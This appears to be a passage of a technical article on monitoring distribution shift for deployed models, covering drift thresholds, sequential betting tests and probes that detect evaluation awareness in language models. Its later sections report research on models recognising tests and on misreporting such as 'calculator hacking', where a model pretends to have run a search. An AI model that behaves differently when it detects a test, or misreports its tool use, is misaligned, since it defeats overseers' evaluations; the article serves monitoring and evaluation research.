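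Evidently AI's *Monitoring embeddings drift*, a course page from another maker of monitoring software, lists the distance between the two samples' means, a domain classifier, and the share of vector entries that have drifted when each is tested separately. It suggests the domain classifier as a good default because the classifier is fairly fast and easy to interpret, but gives no alarm threshold for any of the methods.

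A threshold copied from elsewhere can cause many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a 14-column table of census data, with every daily batch drawn from the reference data. One detector applied the industry's standard threshold of 0.2 to the population stability index, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between two histograms. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. With ten equally filled bins, sampling noise alone gives an average index of about 9/n for a batch of n, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.09 for a batch of 100. Since 0.09 is well below the threshold, rare or empty bins probably added to the noise.

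### Setting a threshold from the reference data

A team can instead set its own threshold, much as DriftLens does. The team draws a thousand random mock windows of 1,000 reference prompts each, scores each window against the remaining reference prompts, and uses the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold. A single check then has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The mock window and the remaining reference data must be the same sizes as the datasets in the live comparison, since both sizes affect the noise. A team with only 1,000 reference prompts would have to compare halves of 500, which would usually make the threshold too high. The team also needs additional data without a shift to check the resulting false-alarm rate. For this reason, *What Changed?* (2026), a benchmark of drift detectors, uses separate data to set thresholds and to evaluate them.

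The threshold allows for the estimator's bias when there is no shift, but it applies to only one check. Random splits also mix prompts from different days and users, so they leave out normal day-to-day variation.

Subtracting the average no-shift score doesn't turn the score into a measurement either. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the distance between the two sample means averages about 2.86 when there is no shift:

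| True distance between means | Average measured distance | After subtracting 2.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 10.40 | 7.54 |

This subtraction corrects the estimate only when the true divergence is zero. The squared distance has the same bias at every value, so subtracting 8.19 before taking the square root would work. Most divergence estimates don't have a constant bias. In the HP example, the average score without a shift is about zero, so subtracting it would leave the estimate at 0.01 instead of 0.20.

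### Checking every day

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of staying silent on a day without a shift. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79 .$$

Daily tests against one fixed reference sample are correlated. Suppose the team tests for an increase along one direction, comparing 1,000 new prompts each day with the same 1,000 reference prompts. Half the variance in each day's result comes from the reference sample. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 40%, but the expected number is still 1.5, because an unlucky reference sample causes alarms on several days.

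The Bonferroni correction would run each of the 30 tests at 0.17%. In the single-direction test, the smallest shift detectable with 80% power on a given day then grows by about half, so detecting the original shift takes 2.3 times as much data. (Singh concludes that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it.)

The correction also requires a fixed number of checks. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives an example from monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another.

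### Tests that stay valid at every look

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that P = Q. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the procedure is:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Using past data only, choose a function g with values between −½ and ½ that should be higher for deployment prompts, and a fraction λ of the wealth to bet.
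3. Take one new reference prompt x and one new deployment prompt y, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(g(y) − g(x)).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If P = Q, g(y) − g(x) averages zero, so no choice of bets can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every prompt, indefinitely, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

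Suppose medical questions rise from 10% to 20% of prompts. Let g be ½ for a medical question and −½ for any other. The best bet is λ = 0.38, and the log of the wealth then grows by about 0.02 per pair of prompts, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 pairs. If the share rises only to 12%, reaching 20 takes about 2,900 pairs, even with the best λ for that shift. A team that doesn't know which topic will change has to learn g during monitoring, which takes longer. For a version that learns g with a kernel, Shekhar and Ramdas proved that the expected number of pairs grows roughly as one over the squared MMD.

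This method uses a new reference prompt in every round, so a fixed sample of 1,000 would run out after 1,000 rounds. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem because they use only one stream. They give each new item a strangeness score, such as its distance to its nearest neighbour, and compute a p-value from its rank among the scores so far. If the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and conformal test martingales work by betting against this.

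*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − ½) for each p-value p, spreading the bets over ε = −1, 0 and 1. If the alarm is set to go off when the wealth reaches c, the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1/c. According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the decision to stop may depend only on the p-values, so a team that stops because some raw prompts look odd loses this guarantee.

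With a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH detected changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations on three tabular datasets. A sequential test that tracked the model's errors took 537, 603 and 803. These were concept shifts, and WATCH used the correct label of every observation, so the delays don't show how quickly a monitor would detect a shift from unlabelled representations. WATCH also includes a monitor that uses only inputs, but the paper's table of delays doesn't cover it.

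### Late changes and the choice of score

The wealth in a conformal test martingale tends to shrink when there is no shift, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) also notes. After months of stable traffic it may be tiny, and it must grow back before the monitor can raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They address this by starting a new bet at every step and combining the bets. In a simulation where the mean moved by 1.2 standard deviations, this cut the delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that occurred latest.

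They also treat a weaker guarantee that limits the average run length, which is the average time to the first false alarm. For a team with 1,000 prompts a day, a run length of 30,000 prompts means a first false alarm after 30 days or more on average, though it may come much sooner. For a run length γ, the best possible delay is about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

observations when γ is large. In the 4,096-dimensional example, where the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, this is about 21 prompts. But that requires a score equivalent to the true density ratio. If the team scores each prompt by its distance from the centre of the reference data, the KL divergence between the scores is only 0.00006 nats. The formula then gives about 170,000 prompts, much longer than the average wait for a false alarm, so the monitor would be useless for this shift.

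The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) learns its score while monitoring. At each step, it estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to separate earlier items from later ones. It bets that the next item will look more like the later ones than a fixed set of calibration items does. The classifier never trains on the calibration set, so the method can reuse this set indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues prove the limit on the average run length only as the calibration set grows, but 30 calibration items were enough in simulations.

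The tests used restaurant reviews, bird photographs, and notes drafted by a clinical AI system before and after a software update. Overall, learned scores detected shifts faster than fixed ones. In the review experiment, mentions of a restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, but a fixed direction built from a written description of this change was still slow to detect it. Being able to describe a change in advance therefore doesn't guarantee a direction in the embedding space that detects it quickly.

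### Dependent users and weekly cycles

All of these guarantees assume that the data are independent or at least exchangeable, and real traffic is neither. The earlier problem of users who write many similar prompts also affects betting, because a run of such prompts makes the p-values predictable even without a shift. The team could build its mock windows from whole users, or count each user's prompts as one observation.

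Calendar effects need a different solution, because the distribution does change. If work-related prompts make up 30% of weekday traffic and 15% of weekend traffic, a monitor with a whole-week reference sample could raise an alarm every weekend. Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays would avoid this but requires a reference sample for each day of the week. The team could also set its threshold from the daily scores of past weeks, in their original order, but twelve weeks give only 84 scores, too few to estimate the 99th percentile reliably.

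A detector whose threshold allows for normal variation also misses real shifts of the same size. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) showed this with detectors that monitor a classifier's errors. With thresholds set on shuffled data, the detectors raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams in their original order. Correcting for dependence solved only part of the problem, because the streams also drifted. Setting thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect an injected change.

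Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had plans for monitoring after deployment. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with hypothesis tests that have explicit error rates, which would also fit the FDA's call for statistically valid monitoring. They prefer two-sample tests to conformal methods, partly because patients' data are correlated over time and within hospitals, which breaks the exchangeability that conformal methods assume. But the two-sample tests they list assume independent data, so the same objection applies to those tests. The tests also compare two points in time, so a hospital that repeats one every week would still need to correct for repeated testing or use a sequential method.

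### When the encoder changes

A new version of the encoder gives different vectors for the same prompts, so old reference vectors can't be compared with new deployment vectors. The team has to encode the reference prompts again, then rebuild the clusters and reset the threshold. It can do this only if it kept the original text, which privacy rules may forbid. Scores from before and after the update also can't be compared, so any long-term trend has to start again. If the team monitors the deployed model's own activations, every update to that model has this effect.

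An outside provider may also change the encoder without notice. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a change would invalidate their false-alarm guarantee. The team could check for this by encoding a few fixed prompts every day, whose vectors should stay the same apart from rounding. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related case, in which the monitor tests scores for exchangeability while the model that produces them keeps learning in use.

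### When there is too much data

The design platform received about 17,000 queries a day, enough for a test to detect differences too small to matter. If the queries were independent, a test at the 5% level would have 80% power to detect a cluster's share rising from 10% to 10.6%. Ordinary day-to-day variation could easily be larger.

With ten clusters, sampling noise would add only about 0.00007 nats to the platform's daily Jensen–Shannon divergence, so setting a threshold well above this value means choosing how large a shift to tolerate. The team has to decide which changes should trigger an alarm, for example a topic's share rising by five percentage points, because neither random splits nor a betting test can determine this. It can then test the monitor on injected shifts of that size.

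## Evaluation and deployment prompts inside language models

A team may face its largest distribution shift on the first day of deployment, because test prompts often differ greatly from real traffic. Research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, has measured this difference inside models. The usual tool is a linear probe, which reduces an activation vector to one number by taking its dot product with a fixed direction. A probe that separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts is a domain classifier. Separating the two is easy, but identifying which difference between them a probe responds to is much harder.

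### A direction built from yes-or-no answers

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Their preferred probe came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. They ran each question with both answers and recorded the activations at the answer letter. The probe direction at layer ℓ is the difference between the two mean activations, scaled to length one:

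$$v_\ell=\frac{\bar a_\ell^{\,\mathrm{test}}-\bar a_\ell^{\,\mathrm{deploy}}}{\big\|\bar a_\ell^{\,\mathrm{test}}-\bar a_\ell^{\,\mathrm{deploy}}\big\|} .$$

A new prompt's score is the average dot product of this direction with the activations at all of the prompt's tokens.

The probe scored an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) with 200 evaluation prompts and 200 deployment prompts. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. The probe's score is probably slightly inflated because layer 23 was chosen as the best of 80 layers on the same prompts.

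With its threshold set on SAD, the probe also classified several other sets of benchmark questions and user prompts with high accuracy, and did so more consistently than five probes trained on other data. It flagged 37% of the prompts in one deception test as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in three others. Some of the real user prompts it wrongly flagged were short maths problems that looked like benchmark questions.

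### From AUROC to total variation distance

An AUROC gives a lower bound on total variation distance (TV), much as a classifier's accuracy does. Suppose some threshold flags a share y of evaluation prompts and a share x of deployment prompts. By definition, y − x can't exceed TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of y against x as the threshold moves, so the curve must stay below the line y = x + TV. Above that line, the unit square contains a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which the area under the curve can never include. Therefore

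$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})} .$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this bound to derive a limit on how well any detector can recognise machine-written text, and constructs a case in which the bound holds exactly.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 35 open models. Their best probe, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.8601 on SAD. This gives

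$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2\times0.1399}\approx0.47 .$$

The bound applies to the prompts as well as the activations, because the score is computed from the prompt.

The bound of 0.47 doesn't account for sampling error or for choosing the best of about 1,100 probes, one for each layer of each model. By a rough calculation with 200 prompts of each kind, adjusting for both lowers the bound to about 0.35. The difference is still large, and chance can't explain it.

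But 0.47 is a poor estimate of how large the distance is. All of these probes were tested on prompts from the same part of SAD, and the bounds vary enormously:

| Probe | AUROC | Lower bound on TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, difference of means (the weakest model) | 0.595 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, difference of means | 0.707 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, difference of means | 0.816 | 0.39 |
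| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, difference of means | 0.860 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, logistic regression | 0.996 | 0.91 |

The last probe's direction came from SAD prompts rather than questions about being tested. In one model, this change raised the bound from 0.23 to 0.91. The two sets of prompts being compared stayed the same, so a low AUROC for one model is no evidence that they are close.

### The format objection

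Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options after the question, while users write freely. A probe trained to tell them apart could therefore learn to detect the layout rather than evaluation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this by varying the format and purpose of prompts separately, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt.

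The evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and the deployment prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Devbunova matched the two sets in length, with 1,076 prompts in each, and trained a logistic regression probe to separate them. To create deployment prompts in a benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT prompts. The evaluation prompts in a casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. Devbunova then trained a second, "paired" probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label.

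The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe's classifications clearly depended on prompt format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. Results at the other layers were similar. Some rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

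Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the real difference between evaluation and deployment, but the evidence for this is weaker. The probe's test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's rewrites instead. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, which a general detector of evaluations should not do. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so the standard probe's 0% there is hard to count as a failure.

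### Replies to the objection

Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe avoids the problem in training, since both versions of each question have the same format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, similarly built their probes from only 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic so that only the wording about evaluation or deployment differed. In six models, the probe at the best layer separated WildChat prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7, better than random directions did. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length, but consider the probe unlikely to depend on these features because its training pairs were matched.

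Even with matched training pairs, the probe's direction can overlap with a format difference in the test data. Suppose the format difference moves the mean activation by 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space where every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Along a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 to that shift, the means would differ by one standard deviation, enough for an AUROC of 0.76. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 and would score 0.54. The probe would therefore score well above random directions even if it had detected only the format difference.

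A result in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) suggests that such accidents do happen. Manek applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 11 models, whose best AUROCs on SAD ranged from 0.586 to 0.873. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the best layer was the first of 48, with an AUROC of 0.754. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, so the first layer's activations are just the vectors for individual tokens, with no information about context. If the training answers are only the letters A and B, the probe direction there is the difference between the vectors for those two letters. That direction has nothing to do with evaluation, yet it separated the prompts better than the probe at any deeper layer. Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and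 make it available earlier can't explain a separation at a layer that has not yet combined any tokens.

Nayan and colleagues also found that the logistic regression probe in the table above kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten SAD prompts, even though the rewrites reduced the model's own accuracy at classifying them from 58% to as low as 34%. But the rewrites added the same instructions before or after every prompt, so the probe could still use any format difference between the evaluation and deployment prompts.

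In their other, stronger reply, Nayan and colleagues tested Devbunova's prompts with probes built from the yes-or-no questions. In ten Gemma models, probes at the best layers had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75. A probe that detected only format would score 0.5 if benchmark format were equally common among the evaluation and deployment prompts. For it to score 0.75, benchmark format would have to be 50 percentage points more common among the evaluation prompts. The probes therefore probably detect something besides format, although it may be the topics or sources of the prompts. Asking the models directly gave a best AUROC of only 0.622 on this dataset.

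In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), similar directions transferred poorly to the related task of predicting when a model would emit a particular marker. Four contrastive directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but all four were below chance on WildChat. A high score on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a direction will score well on another pair.

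### When the label and the source coincide

Evaluation prompts and deployment prompts nearly always come from different datasets. Every difference between the datasets therefore predicts whether a prompt is labeled evaluation or deployment, and no analysis of those data alone can determine which difference is relevant.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) encountered the same difficulty with types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probes on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they statistically removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probes detected format. However, each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the effect of the source also removes any average difference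 between the types. A linear probe would therefore fall to chance whether it had detected format or reasoning.

Breaking the link requires new data, such as Devbunova's rewritten prompts. Rewriting leaves its own traces, as the accidental answers showed, so it would be safer to have the same model rewrite both sets. The team should also train a new classifier after each change, since an old probe can stop working because its particular cue is gone, even if other differences remain.

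### When every evaluation set is easy to recognise

Once the probe has been built, detecting these differences takes few prompts. With an AUROC of 0.86, a rank test on the probe's scores needs about eight prompts from each set for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Devbunova's standard probe would need about four benchmark questions and four user prompts. If it ranks all four benchmark questions above all four user prompts, the p-value is 1/70. These samples are much smaller than the worst-case sample sizes because the shift is large and its direction is already known.

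The size of such a shift is much harder to use. Take two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means move steadily apart, and a probe that points exactly along the shift:

| Distance between means | AUROC | Lower bound on TV | True TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.31 | 0.383 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.954 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 18 |
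| 8 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.9999 | 32 |

Doubling the distance from 4 to 8 raises the total variation distance by less than 0.05. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the measured AUROCs in the last two rows would differ by about 0.00001 on average, while a single mislabelled prompt would change either by about 0.001. KL divergence continues to grow, but as described earlier, a sample of that size can't guarantee a value above 6.9 nats without further assumptions, and classifier-based estimates become unreliable at large distances.

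Suppose the team wants to know which of two evaluation sets is closer to its traffic. One contains questions its users asked, rewritten with four answer options. The other contains trivia questions in the same format. If no user ever writes a question with four options, the total variation distance from the traffic is exactly 1 for both sets, because the format alone separates them completely from the traffic. The team would almost certainly consider the first set more representative, but the distance can't show this difference. Wasserstein distance and MMD don't necessarily reach a maximum here, but a large format difference can still dominate them.

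Existing evaluations are close to this situation. OpenAI found that a prompted detector flagged at least 98.9% of traditional evaluation transcripts and about 5% of production ones, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.94. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models several questions about whether each transcript came from an evaluation, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that classified it as one. Averaged over three recent models, scores were above 0.83 on a range of benchmarks, which leaves little room to rank the benchmarks. The result also depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as evaluation when asked whether the motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, but more than 89% when asked about the transcripts' origin.

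Factors unrelated to evaluation also affected the scores. In a separate experiment on deployment transcripts alone, which model wrote the responses explained 11% of the variation. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most deployment-like. A team that compares whole conversations, instead of only prompts, could therefore mistake a change of model for a difference between tests and real use.

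Removing the obvious signs of a test from a prompt may do little to change how a probe classifies it. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used Nguyen and colleagues' probe to score 371 role-playing prompts for realism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times to sound more natural, without labels, headings or lists, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most deployment-like. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold for deployment rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. The probe may have been responding to the artificial scenarios, which the rewriting was meant to preserve, or to something unrelated to realism, and the score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

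A narrower measure can sometimes rank evaluation sets when total variation distance can't. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that translated a model's activations into text and looked for signs that the model had recognised an evaluation. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. The gaps between the two tests and real conversations give lower bounds on total variation distance of only about 0.25 and 0.15, far below what a simple detector of programming tasks would probably give. But they measure one specific difference, and by that measure SWE-bench Verified is further from real conversations than the destructive-coding test is.

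## Does a larger divergence mean worse model behaviour?

A team can detect a shift and measure it accurately without learning whether its model now makes more mistakes. Total variation distance, MMD and every other symmetric divergence stay the same when the two samples are swapped, but the swap turns a fall in accuracy into a rise. For example, the divergence is the same whether users move from calculus to simple arithmetic or from arithmetic to calculus. To connect a divergence with errors, the team needs either an assumption about the correct answers or some of those answers.

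### What unlabelled inputs leave open

No formula can give a useful upper limit on the model's error rate in deployment using only the labelled reference data, the unlabelled deployment inputs and the model. All three could be identical in two cases, yet the model could answer every deployment input correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other. The formula would give the same limit in both cases, so the limit would have to be 100% to hold in both.

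Model behaviour can stay the same when the divergence is large and get worse when it is zero, as earlier examples showed. A new date in every system prompt makes the total variation distance 1 even if no answer changes, and the turntable photographs were a real case of a harmless shift. A change in the tax rate makes answers wrong while the divergence between the questions asked before and after it stays at zero.

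The usual response is to assume covariate shift, under which each input keeps the same probability of a wrong answer. The error rate can then rise by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, the same limit that applied earlier to the frequency of refusals. A distance of 0.02 would limit the rise to two percentage points.

This guarantee requires an upper limit on the distance, while domain classifiers and probes give only lower limits. The samples alone can't provide an upper limit either, because if no prompt appears in both, they could have come from two distributions that don't overlap at all. If the true distance is 1, as with the new dates, the guarantee rules nothing out.

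### One observed shift, two causes

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the cause of a shift determines its effect. A music streaming service uses a model to predict which users will cancel, and its records show that activity has fallen. Users may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a database fault may have failed to match some users with their listening history and recorded their activity as zero. In that case, their risk of cancelling hasn't changed, but the model receives wrong inputs.

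Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled reference users who resemble the current ones, which assumes that equal records mean equal risk. Optimal transport pairs each current user with a reference user and copies the label, which assumes that only the records have changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate over 30 simulations:

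| Cause of the shift | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption matched the cause. When both causes were present, assuming nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method. Knowing the exact size of the fall in activity wouldn't have helped to choose between the methods.

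### Prompt shift and performance in WildChat

The study by Seegmiller and Preum provides the most direct evidence on whether larger prompt shifts are associated with worse answers. Of its 192 settings, 64 compare earlier with later prompts, 56 compare groups of users, and 72 compare regions. The study groups users by both how early they started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. The nine regions include California, Paris and Tokyo.

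Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers. These 81 mismatched models represent models deployed to users unlike those they were trained on. Each was compared with a model fine-tuned on data from the deployment setting. In every setting, both models answered the same 100 deployment prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the mismatched model's answer worse.

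| Comparison | Average MAUVE (1 = no visible shift) | Mismatched model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

User groups are closer to each other than time periods are, as measured by MAUVE, yet the loss rate between user groups is twice as high. The paper's three other measures, which include word overlap, also rank user groups as the closest, so MAUVE's clustering doesn't explain the mismatch. Prompts from Tokyo and California show the same mismatch. Their MAUVE score was 0.54, equal to the average over time, but the models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons.

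Part of this gap may come from the time settings, where the competing model trains on all months up to and including the test month, including those the mismatched model trained on. For example, when the test month is month 7, the mismatched model might have trained on months 0 to 3 and the competing model on months 0 to 7. If the competing model's data are spread evenly over the months, half of them come from months 0 to 3 and only an eighth from month 7. In the other settings, all of the competing model's data come from the target group or region. The time settings therefore probably understate how much a fully matched model would gain, and the 44% isn't strictly comparable with the 87%.

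The loss rates also don't show whether a model's answers got worse, because a model could answer new prompts as well as it answered old ones and still lose to a specialist. In the time settings, the mismatched models won 46% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so older training data put them at only a small disadvantage. For user groups, they won 2%, which is surprisingly low for a shift that MAUVE rates as moderate. This figure would be easier to interpret if the study had also compared models trained on separate random samples.

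Within the time settings, Seegmiller and Preum found that shift and loss both grow as the gap between training and deployment lengthens. But the growth in loss must be small. For each base model, the loss rate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across the time settings, and judging only 100 prompts would produce that much variation by itself. After allowing for rounding, at most about 2 points of real variation are possible, even though MAUVE varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.18. A falling MAUVE score might still be a useful warning for a team that follows one user base over time, but the team can't use the relation between score and loss from one kind of shift to predict the loss from another.

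### Measuring behaviour on real prompts

A team with logs of real prompts can measure behaviour on them directly, without computing a divergence. OpenAI published a method for doing this before a model's release in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user turns from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that turn.
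2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the rate it finds as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for this purpose. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes correctly, while OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

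The simulation did not beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed since the previous model, which favours the no-change forecast. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

This method also largely avoids the problem of recognisable tests. The detector described earlier, which flagged nearly all traditional evaluation transcripts, classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions. The similar rates don't prove that the two distributions are close, since they imply only that the total variation distance is at least 0.003. But the simulated conversations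 reuse real user prompts, so only the model's responses and the results of its tool calls can differ.

### How much of the error came from the prompts

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of prompt shift from other sources of error. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and compared its rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. Both used the same kind of prompts, so any difference came from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The difference between the two simulations shows the effect of the change in prompts.

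The environment caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

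That factor directly measures how much a change in prompts altered the model's behaviour, which is what the team wants to know. It applies to two consecutive releases of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming similar results when a new model can do things the previous one couldn't.

A much larger shift had only a modest effect on average. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat conversations, which are two to three years old, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The errors varied widely between behaviours, though. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that they were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. WildChat contains little such work. A single divergence between WildChat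 and current traffic couldn't have shown which forecasts the shift in prompts would make much worse and which it would barely affect.

For a model already in use, the team can grade the answers to its 1,000 logged prompts and compare them with its 1,000 graded evaluation answers, without simulating anything. If accuracy was 95% in the evaluation, this comparison has 80% power to detect a fall to about 92%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The length of the representation doesn't affect this comparison. The main drawbacks are the work of grading and any mistakes the grader makes.

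### Looking for harm without labels

Some tests try to detect only harmful shifts, using unlabelled inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces one called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to reproduce the training labels but disagree with the deployed model on as many deployment inputs as possible. Disagreement should be difficult if the training data determine the answers to those inputs, so when it is easy, the deployed model's answers there are partly arbitrary.

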